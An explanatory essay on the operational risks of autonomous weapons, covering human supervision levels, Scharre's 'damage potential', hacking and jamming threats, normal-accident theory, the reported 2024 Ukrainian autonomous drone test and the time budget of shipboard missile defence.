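# Autonomous weapons that decide quickly with little human oversight: hacking and operational risk

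## How autonomous weapons work and where things can go wrong

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Navies have relied on some for decades, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones include small drones that carry target-recognition software and can keep flying after losing contact with their pilots. Much of the debate about such weapons concerns law and morality. Operational risk is a narrower question of how likely a weapon is to do something its operators did not intend, and how much harm would follow. The weapon can harm civilians or its own side, and in a tense standoff a mistaken strike can start fighting that neither government wanted.

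These weapons are risky because they act quickly, have little or no human supervision, and are open to enemy interference. Any one of these conditions alone leaves some protection. A fast weapon that enemies can't interfere with fails only by accident, and engineers can work to make accidents rare. If a weapon is open to attack but needs a person's approval for every shot, that person may notice something odd and refuse. When all three conditions are present, an enemy can cause a failure deliberately, choose the worst moment for it, and expect several wrong attacks before anyone reacts. An enemy can also cut a weapon off from its human supervisor by jamming its radio. US Senator Gallego's office has asked the Pentagon to answer questions about these risks by 26 June 2026, including how new rules would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons and whether adversaries might deliberately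 cause incidents so that the United States loses access to foreign bases.

A weapon that attacks quickly can make several wrong attacks before its operator stops it. For illustration, suppose a defensive gun attacks a new target every five seconds, and its operator needs thirty seconds to notice a problem, identify it and halt the gun. The gun would make about six wrong attacks in that time, or about three if the operator needed only fifteen seconds. If the operator had no way to halt the gun, it would continue until it ran out of ammunition or targets.

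In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it or it stops. Damage potential grows with the delay before correction, the speed of attack, the power of the weapon, the ammunition it carries and the distance it can cover. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small quadcopter armed with a pistol. Both could be equally autonomous, but the bomber would be far more dangerous. Scharre adds that identical weapons usually share their software flaws, so a military has to add up the damage potential of every copy in use at the time.

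### Who can stop the weapon

Scharre classifies weapons by what a person can do while the weapon is operating. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to approve each attack ("human in the loop"). A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can halt it ("human on the loop"). A fully autonomous weapon performs its task without anyone able to watch and halt it ("human out of the loop"), usually because it has no communications link.

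These categories describe what a person can do in principle. Approval provides little control if the operator lacks the information to judge what is on the screen, and a halt button is little help if the weapon works faster than the operator can think. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car, where a steering wheel helps an attentive driver at low speed but gives a distracted driver in dense motorway traffic "merely the illusion of control".

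The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) similarly counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator, even if someone can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the specific targets, as when a missile finds its way to a particular formation of enemy tanks that the operator has chosen. If the operator has chosen only a model of tank and the weapon searches for tanks of that model, the weapon is autonomous.

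The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. One example is a drone strike on an ambulance misidentified as an armoured car. The definition also includes attacks on the right target that do more damage to the surroundings than the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent would allow. The department's list of causes of failure includes both ordinary faults, such as coding errors and human error, and enemy action, such as cyber-attacks, jamming and decoys. The difference matters greatly to engineers because an enemy, unlike a bug, adapts to their fixes.

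### From sensing to reporting

A small drone with a camera and an explosive charge might be sent to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a strip of land behind the front. Its task has five steps: sensing, classifying, deciding, attacking and reporting. People make many of the important choices before the first step. Engineers train the recognition software on a large collection of pictures, and a commander sets the types of target, the boundaries of the area and a time limit. An enemy can also interfere at this stage through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from so that it later misbehaves. If someone adds pictures of tanks labelled as tractors, the finished drone may fly past real tanks.

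Once in the air, the drone uses a camera to sense its surroundings and satellite signals to work out its position. A person may be watching the video over a radio link. The enemy's simplest countermeasure is jamming, which means drowning out a radio or navigation signal so that nobody can use it. For example, a strong transmitter near the front can reduce the video to static. Spoofing, which is subtler, means feeding a system false signals or data that it accepts as genuine. A counterfeit satellite signal can make the drone miscalculate its position by several kilometres. The boundary set by the commander then shifts by the same distance, and the drone may search a village that the commander meant to exclude.

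Next the software classifies what the camera has detected, usually by giving each object a label and a confidence score. If the link is working, an operator can compare the label with the picture. An enemy can exploit this step with an adversarial input, which is an object, pattern or signal made to cause a machine-learning system to misclassify. For example, a design painted on a lorry's roof could lead the software to label the lorry a tank. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment with software that generally identified objects about as well as people do. When shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the software labelled them as animals and other things with more than 99.6% confidence. The experiment shows that a high confidence score is a poor safeguard when the input is unlike anything in the training data, but it involved no weapons and is too old to provide an error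 rate for a modern drone.

The software then checks whether the label is on the target list, whether the score is high enough and whether the object lies inside the boundary. If all three conditions are met, a semi-autonomous drone waits for a human to approve the attack, a supervised one attacks unless somebody stops it, and a fully autonomous one attacks without human oversight. An enemy who has worked out these rules can exploit the weapon's predictable behaviour, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". For example, a drone that attacks anything warm and tank-shaped will be wasted on a heated plywood dummy. The more familiar kind of hacking is intrusion, in which someone breaks into a system's computers or communications and changes what they do. Scharre gives the example of two researchers who in 2015 took remote control of the steering, brakes and transmission of cars on the road.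 An intruder in a weapon's control link might forge an approval or alter the target list.

During the attack, the drone dives at its target. An operator with an abort link, a channel for stopping a weapon after launch, can still call it off for a few seconds unless the enemy has jammed the link. This drone explodes when it hits, so it can attack only once. A larger aircraft that fires and flies on goes back to sensing with the same flaw, and can attack again with its remaining ammunition.

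Reporting gets the least attention of the five steps, though it determines whether anyone learns of a mistake before the next launch. A drone with a working link can send back pictures of what it hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that without a link, nobody can verify what the drone detected or targeted, even after the strike. A unit that sends out ten such drones a day could repeat the same error for weeks.

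Poisoning and intrusion require some access to the weapon's data, suppliers or computers. An enemy can jam or spoof signals, paint patterns and build dummies without that access, because these attacks use only the signals and images that the weapon must take in to work. Securing the computers is therefore necessary, but it leaves much of the attack surface (all the points at which an enemy can reach or influence the system) unchanged.

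### Why people dispute the word "autonomous"

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how clever the machine is, so quite simple machines qualify. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that the US government, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this approach, and that it includes ordinary equipment that is decades old. Everyday usage is different. Scharre notes that people tend to call a toaster or a landmine "automatic", a more complex rule-following machine "automated", and a machine that learns "autonomous", with no agreed boundaries between the three.

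Britain's defence ministry once used a much narrower definition. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* recounts that the ministry's 2011 wording required a system to understand "higher level intent and direction", which comes close to requiring a general artificial intelligence. A government using that wording could have supported a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up anything in its arsenal, while one using the American wording would have had to consider whether the ban covered weapons on its ships.

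The argument continues in the United States. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software and sensors that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update. Diplomats often describe the remedy as "meaningful human control", but an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague and too contentious, and suggests "mindful" instead.

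Complexity and supervision are separate properties, and much of the confusion comes from conflating them. A thermostat in an empty house is very simple, yet it runs without supervision. A weapon with an elaborate recognition system is complex, but it is closely supervised if a person must approve every shot. Failures are harder to foresee in a complex system, and they can last longer when nobody is supervising it.

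Scharre gives two reasons for taking complexity seriously. First, large programs contain many errors. Typical commercial software has 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lowest of those rates it would have about 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Second, parts that work separately can fail when they interact with each other or with the outside world. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line on their way to a Pacific deployment, their onboard computers shut down because of a problem that testing had not revealed.

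Scharre also acknowledges the benefits of complexity. A more sophisticated weapon can handle more situations, while a very simple one may fail as soon as conditions change. But operators are less sure of the more sophisticated weapon's limits. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) warn that opaque, unpredictable systems that act quickly raise the danger of unintended escalation. They also found no mention of safety or security in the descriptions of most of the US military research programmes on autonomy and AI that they examined. Those descriptions came from 2020 budget documents, which show how the programmes were presented and may understate the engineers' work on safety and security.

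### What is already in use

Ship and missile defences are the oldest common examples of autonomous weapons. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without an order for each one, and the Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode. Crews use these modes because a low-flying missile may appear over the horizon a minute or less before it hits. In most cases a person supervises and can stop the firing. The targets are supposed to be machines, which lowers the danger to people, but some aircraft have people aboard.

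The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is more autonomous but uses less sophisticated technology. It flies over an area for hours, listens for radar transmissions and dives into a radar that matches its programming. Its operators choose the area and the kind of signal, and the munition selects the particular radar. Scharre classes it as fully autonomous and contrasts it with the HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar its operator has already selected. The two can use similar sensors, but only the HARM's operator knows in advance which radar the weapon will attack.

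Many drones in Ukraine are partly autonomous. A pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming is often heaviest. This is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition because a person chose the target, whether or not anyone can still call off the attack. Once the link is lost, nobody can stop the drone if a family walks up to the vehicle. Some drones have since gone beyond lock-on, including an experimental Russian one that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

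### The test near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers concerns a Ukrainian test in mid-2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the claim public on 10 June 2026, based on an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He said ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy whatever they found in a set area. The drones had no video feed or other link to their operators, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, an aviation news report that quotes the interview. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers.

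Kokhanovskyy has a reason to advertise what the drones can do, because he sells them and would like Ukraine to relax its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. However, he also told the magazine that the company had not repeated the trial, which a seller would have little reason to volunteer. The drones sent nothing back, so any count of the dead must have come from some other observer. Two days after the magazine's report, German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented the story as an arms maker's assertion. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in August, still included the qualifier "if confirmed". By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz was treating the deaths as established, but quoted only Kokhanovskyy about them.

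The technical part of the story is easy to believe, because flying to an area and attacking whatever a camera detects there demands much less of the software than telling a soldier from a farmer. According to Kokhanovskyy, the drones did not make that distinction, so avoiding civilians depended entirely on the choice of area. If the operators were right that only enemy soldiers were there, the test was lawful or close to it, but they had no way of finding out in time if they were wrong.

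People who agree on most of these facts still draw different conclusions. Some hold that a person must be able to stop the weapon, because no amount of testing will catch every failure. Scharre agrees about testing but does not call for an absolute rule. He asks militaries to weigh the risk against the weapon's usefulness and to team people with machines whenever possible. Others think waiting for a person is the greater danger, and a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks argues that militaries need AI-enabled weapons, citing Ukraine, where electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz and many campaigners argue that only binding international limits will contain the risk, since existing law depends on human intentions, which are hard to establish once a drone has chosen its own target.

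## The view that a person must be able to stop the weapon

Scharre argues that a person should be able to stop an autonomous weapon even if it can attack its targets lawfully under most conditions. People also make terrible mistakes in war, and Scharre allows that a machine may make fewer, but the argument concerns the size of the mistakes. A weapon that nobody can stop goes on failing for longer. Better software can make such failures rarer without making them smaller.

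### Predicting and correcting

According to Scharre, an operator controls an autonomous weapon only if they can predict how it will behave where it is used, including when it will fail, and can correct it if the prediction is wrong. For example, a commander who knows that a drone tends to mistake buses for troop carriers can keep it away from bus routes. Without that knowledge, the commander needs a way to recall the drone after it first attacks a bus.

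Scharre thinks operators may be able to manage the risk of a simple weapon by using it only in narrow, controlled settings. The harder a weapon is to predict, the more important it is that people can correct it, and a military gives up that ability when it sends out a weapon with no communications link to a person.

Scharre divides risk in a similar way, into the probability of a failure and its consequences. Testing, secure software and training mostly lower the probability. A person who can intervene limits the consequences, even after failing to prevent the first error, so Scharre calls the person a fail-safe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, with people at the controls both times. Scharre still sees the episode as support for human control, because the crews regained control before many more aircraft were lost.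 Another mistaken shootdown was a real danger, since the day after the first loss a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. No one knows how many more aircraft a Patriot without a crew would have shot down.

Damage potential gives planners a way to estimate the consequences. It depends partly on what Scharre calls inherent hazard, which covers the warhead, the type of target and the surroundings. A drone with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on how many times the weapon can repeat a mistake before someone corrects it, and over how wide an area.

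### Four ways to attack a radar

To isolate the effect of human control, Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software against enemy radars. Two exist, the HARM missile and the Harpy munition. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles, return to base and go out again.

| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time in the air | Wrong attacks if the software fails |
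|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | At most one per launch |
| Harpy | The munition | More than 2.5 hours | At most one per launch, anywhere in a wide area |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote controller, before each shot | Long enough to search a wide area | One, if the controller then refuses the next shot |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

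Suppose the shared software starts to mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars. A HARM would strike the wrong object only if one happened to lie within its narrow field of view during its flight of a few minutes. A Harpy would be more dangerous, even with a warhead of the same size, because it searches for hours and has more chances to find something it misidentifies. After one bad strike, the operators can stop launching either weapon, but they may have no way to recall the Harpies already in the air.

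The two drones could be the same model of aircraft. One radios its target data to a controller, perhaps with a picture, and waits for an answer. If the first missile goes astray, the controller can refuse to fire the second. The other drone keeps firing until it has no missiles left, possibly thousands of miles from where it started. Almost all the difference in the harm they can do comes from the controller's chance to refuse the second shot.

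Operators also make different decisions when they launch these weapons. The HARM's operator can consider whether one particular radar stands among houses, while the Harpy's operator can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is worth the likely harm to civilians.

A reusable drone creates a further problem. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack, but a government might well send a reusable drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis without having decided to attack. If the drone is allowed to select its own targets, it could in effect start the shooting. This could happen without any software error, because the drone could correctly identify an enemy radar and strike it when the government did not want it hit.

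### Counting wrong attacks

A small calculation shows how much a supervisor is worth. The figures are invented for illustration. Assume that a failing weapon always has something in view and treats all of it as a target. Up to the moment when someone stops it, or its task ends:

wrong attacks = the smaller of (ammunition) and (rate of attack × delay)

For example, a faulty weapon might carry 12 missiles and attack 6 times a minute. If a supervisor needs one minute to notice the fault and halt the weapon, it makes 6 wrong attacks. Without a supervisor, it could make 180 wrong attacks during a 30-minute task if it had enough missiles, but it uses up its 12 within two minutes. If the weapon must wait for approval before each attack, it makes 1 wrong attack, provided the operator sees what the first missile hit and refuses the next request.

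Changing the delay shows where supervision stops helping. The last column is for a weapon that has the same 12 shots but attacks ten times as fast.

| Delay before the supervisor halts the weapon | Wrong attacks at 6 a minute | Wrong attacks at 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 12 |
| 2 minutes | 12 | 12 |

The supervisor becomes useless if stopping the weapon takes as long as the weapon takes to use all its ammunition, which is two minutes for the slower weapon and twelve seconds for the faster one. A supervisor who reacts in thirty seconds prevents nine wrong attacks by the slower weapon and none by the faster one, though both have a "human on the loop".

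The same arithmetic suggests ways to limit harm without a supervisor. A weapon can't make more than two wrong attacks if it carries only two missiles or, at the slower rate, if it shuts itself down after twenty seconds. Scharre's framework allows for such limits, since damage potential includes ammunition and reach. It therefore supports the demand for a human stop most strongly for a weapon that carries many shots on a long mission, and less strongly for a single-use drone on a short one. But a military can get around a small magazine by launching more drones.

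### Normal accidents

Scharre doubts that engineers can make failures so rare that the delay before correction would hardly matter. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Such systems are complex because their parts can affect one another in ways no designer foresaw, and tightly coupled because trouble in one part passes quickly to the next, leaving little opportunity for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

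The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied the reactor with cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

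The trained people watching the plant reacted quickly, but they couldn't understand what they were seeing, and some of what they did made things worse. Complexity can therefore slow correction even when someone is supervising.

Scharre answers that having a person approve each attack puts some slack back into the system. The weapon has to stop between engagements, so a single fault can't lead straight to a series of strikes. Scharre compares the person to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. This reply is stronger because a weapon's operator can usually stop firing and work out the cause later, while a reactor's operators had to find out what was wrong to keep the core cool. The exception is a ship or base under missile attack, where ceasing fire may be the most dangerous choice.

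Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, which matters a great deal. Scharre illustrates this with the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in only eleven engagements. That is a dreadful record. Yet sixty batteries were deployed, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of error at each encounter would sound safe to most officials, but could still shoot down hundreds of friendly aircraft in a large campaign.

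Organisations are also bad at estimating small chances. After NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers there put the odds of losing a shuttle as high as one in 100, while managers put them as low as one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle within the next hundred missions.

Scharre also reports evidence on the other side. The US Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of design checks and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. So a determined organisation can make a complex and dangerous machine much safer. Scharre replies that the submarine service is small and unusual, that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and that nobody could impose such standards on every unit in every country that fields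 autonomous weapons. This reply seems right for cheap, mass-produced drones, but it is less convincing for a few expensive systems operated by one careful navy.

### What an enemy adds

Unlike a nuclear plant, where everyone who works there wants it to run safely, a weapon has to work against enemies who want it to fail. They conceal what they are doing, leave little time for decisions and send out their own machines, which the other side has not been able to test against. They also look for faults to exploit. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a military has to expect a rival intelligence service to study its systems, discover how they fail and then trigger those failures. Accident statistics are a poor guide in such conditions, because a fault that would occur by chance once in a million encounters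 may occur every day once an enemy has learned how to cause it.

A person can sometimes spot a deception that a machine would miss. A soldier who gets a radio order to attack friendly troops may well suspect a trick, and if the target coordinates are those of the soldier's own base, somebody will probably question them. Software makes such checks only if an engineer included them.

Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* makes this argument on security grounds. When Afghan soldiers turned on the American troops they served with, the harm stayed local, but someone who breaks into a networked system might turn whole squadrons of drones against their own side at once. The essay accepts highly automated weapons where speed is critical. In other cases, it recommends that the military keep more people in the loop and train them to navigate, communicate and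 fight without computers, so that they notice when a machine begins to go wrong.

Scharre's favourite example of human doubt is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre added that Petrov had checked with the ground radars, which had detected nothing, and had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The interviewer suggested that today's language models might have reasoned just as well. Scharre conceded that they might, but asked how reliably, since no one has data on real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test them on.

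Petrov's case is a single example, chosen because it ended well. He also had a second source of information, a reason to distrust the machine and a few minutes to think, which many weapon operators lack.

An enemy may also attack the means of stopping the weapon. Crews of today's ship and base defences sit close to their weapons, give commands over wires and can physically disable the equipment. A distant supervisor depends on a radio link and software. An intruder who could make the weapon attack the wrong targets might also lock the supervisor out. This would be a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a weakness. Scharre gives the civilian example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut off mains power and the tsunami that followed flooded twelve of the thirteen backup generators. A stop control therefore gives much better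 protection if it doesn't depend on the computers and links that an enemy would have to corrupt to misdirect the weapon.

### Dividing the work

Scharre separates three jobs that a weapon's operator may do. The first is essential operation, such as steering a bomb that can't guide itself. The second is judging whether an attack is morally justified. The third is acting as a fail-safe. He accepts that a machine can take over the first job, and often do it better, while a person keeps the other two.

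An incident from the Kosovo war shows all three together. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E were guiding a bomb by its camera towards a reported radar site in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed steering, but a crew with a picture and an abort link could still have called off the attack.

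The American C-RAM system, a gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, divides the work between computers and a person roughly as Scharre has in mind. The computers track the incoming round, aim the gun and mark no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the airspace is clear, and presses a button. The computers and the person each guard against errors that the other is prone to.

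Scharre also used chess as a model, writing in 2016 that the best player in the world was a human working with a computer. This is weak support for an argument about weapons. He acknowledged in a footnote that in games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the human added nothing and might do harm. He wrote that this time limit would probably rise as computers improved, until humans added nothing at any speed. Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden pieces. War regularly produces situations for which nobody has written rules, and that is a better reason to keep a person involved.

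Someone must decide in advance what a weapon will do if its communication link fails. Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed aircraft in this situation. On "fail safe", it attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and protects itself by jamming or other non-lethal means. On "fail dangerous", it may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. On "fail deadly", it may attack new targets on its own. Scharre thinks "fail dangerous" might sometimes be justified, but doubts that militaries need "fail deadly" for attack. He expects them to keep some communication even under heavy jamming, by having a person in a nearby aircraft approve targets over a short-range link that is hard to jam.

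The war in Ukraine has contradicted one of Scharre's expectations. He thought that fully autonomous weapons for attacking people would have little military use, because communications would be contested mainly where the worthwhile targets were radars, airfields and missile launchers. But jamming is also heavy along the trenches, where Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly killed soldiers in 2024.

This view does not amount to a ban on autonomous weapons. More than thirty countries already had defences with supervised autonomous modes when Scharre wrote, and he considers their value clear because a salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he gives two compelling reasons for taking people out of the loop entirely: a threat too fast for people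 to respond to, and an aircraft that has lost contact with its controller. He also accepts that a country fighting for its existence may reasonably take larger risks.

### If the operator misses the fault

The argument depends on the operator noticing that something is wrong. In a footnote, Scharre assumes that the person has enough information to make a real decision and isn't approving attacks as a formality. ARI thinks this often fails in practice because, under time pressure and with a machine that is usually right, operators start approving its decisions without checking them. The crew that shot down the British aircraft in 2003 had approved the shot. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also treats the central issue as partly whether the people who work with these systems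 can exercise appropriate judgement.

Suppose the invented weapon with 12 missiles waits for approval before each attack, and the operator has the same chance of catching each mistaken target. If that chance is one in two, the weapon makes about one wrong attack on average before the operator catches a mistake. If it is one in ten, the average is about six and a half, slightly worse than the supervised weapon with its one-minute delay. An operator who approves everything allows all 12 wrong attacks. The chance is unlikely to stay the same from one target to the next, because an operator who trusted the machine the first time will probably trust it again.

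ARI wants Congress to give operators at least five seconds to make a decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences that must act without delay. ARI based the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It reports that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and understand little more after about seven.

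The same paper says that an operator with ten seconds or less can't take in a recommendation and override it. By that standard five seconds is too short, and ARI itself calls it a bare minimum that will achieve little without training and clear displays. A weapon that attacks every ten seconds would already give its operator those five seconds. ARI's rule would mainly change the default, so that a weapon would have to wait for a person unless a commander could justify an exception.

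A second weakness is that Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with one whose human check works. Real operators get tired and frightened, and some commit crimes. In the invented example, an unsupervised weapon makes twelve wrong attacks each time it fails, and a weapon with an alert approver makes one. If the unsupervised weapon fails less than a twelfth as often as the supervised one, it does less harm in total.

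Scharre would not be satisfied with that total. People's errors tend to be scattered, because different people misjudge different things, while a machine's errors come in clusters. Losing twelve friendly aircraft in two minutes during a crisis could do far more damage than losing twelve over a long campaign. This is a good reason to consider the worst case as well as the average, but it doesn't show that the human check does better on both, and Scharre has no failure rates for autonomous weapons that would show it.

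### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Scharre now gives weight to the opposing case, and told 80,000 Hours that there is a "super strong argument" that AI could reduce suffering in war, because people kill so many civilians through crimes, accidents and imprecise weapons. He still worries most that machines fail badly outside the conditions they were built for, and that people don't expect it. For example, people who see a car stay in its lane assume that it will drive safely in general, but it may then hit a parked fire engine. For the same reason, he expects weapons to perform worse in war than in peacetime tests.

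Scharre also puts more weight than before on controlling escalation. A commander can tell a ship's captain to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and rely on the captain to work out what that means. Scharre is not confident that a machine would understand the consequences as a captain would. He has also become more open about the weakness of human checks. In a March 2026 podcast, as summarised by Rosa Del Mar (2026), he warns about people who are nominally in the loop but rubber-stamp what the AI produces.

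A former US Army Ranger makes a different case for the same conclusion. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 that had gone on for twenty hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants people to make every lethal decision in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

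The story is told honestly, and it doesn't obviously support its author's conclusion, since a trained person with several sources of information made the error. Ramos's case rests on the claim that machines calculate but cannot judge, and that more data and computing power won't change this. If that claim is false, much of the case fails. Scharre's argument would still hold, because Scharre already accepts that the machine is good at its job and asks only who can stop it when it fails.

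Competition is the greater threat to Scharre's position. He likes to quote a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, about how the United States should respond if rivals adopt machines that make worse decisions but make them faster. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries may feel they have to keep up even if they are uncomfortable about it. Nobody can pause a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading when its algorithms behave erratically. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but says he doesn't know how anyone would enforce one.

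## The view that waiting for a person is the greater danger

Many officers, officials and engineers think modern war consists largely of Scharre's two exceptions, threats too fast for people and weapons that have lost contact with their controllers. They worry that a missile could hit a ship while its officers are still deciding, or that a jammed drone could fail to reach its target, so that infantry have to attack the position instead. They add that people also make terrible mistakes, and that a country whose weapons wait for a person may lose to one whose weapons don't.

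### A ship's time budget

Some anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the water, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, gives the distance at which the radar can first detect such a missile:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height in metres + √missile height in metres)

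For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers it in about 92 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second takes about 33 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the radar takes 8 seconds to establish a track, the ship's interceptor missiles average one kilometre a second, and the captain wants to destroy the attacker at least 3 km away. A careful captain would also want time to see whether the first interceptor missed, which takes perhaps 5 seconds, and to fire a second, so the first has to launch much earlier.

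| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from horizon to ship | 92 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Time for people to decide, with one shot | 71 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time for people to decide, with a second shot in reserve | 61 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time per decision if four missiles arrive together, one shot at each | 18 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

An alert crew can deal with a single slow missile. Against a fast one, a person has time to press a button but not to investigate, and a salvo of four leaves less than the five seconds that ARI considers a bare minimum for a human decision. The last line of defence is the Phalanx gun, which fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. A slow missile crosses that mile in five seconds and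 a fast one in two.

Before the missile appears, people can still keep friendly aircraft away, choose which directions the ship will defend automatically, and rehearse their responses. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, writes that the operator of a gun of this kind normally picks the targets, switches the gun to automatic if there are too many to handle, and keeps an override switch. In the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024, the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" to deal with a ballistic missile, its commander told reporters. According to Stancy, in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, the crew still made the decisions, relying on responses it had planned in advance.

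An earlier case shows how waiting can go wrong. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, and 37 sailors died. The frigate's Phalanx gun never fired. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said there was no time to switch it to automatic.

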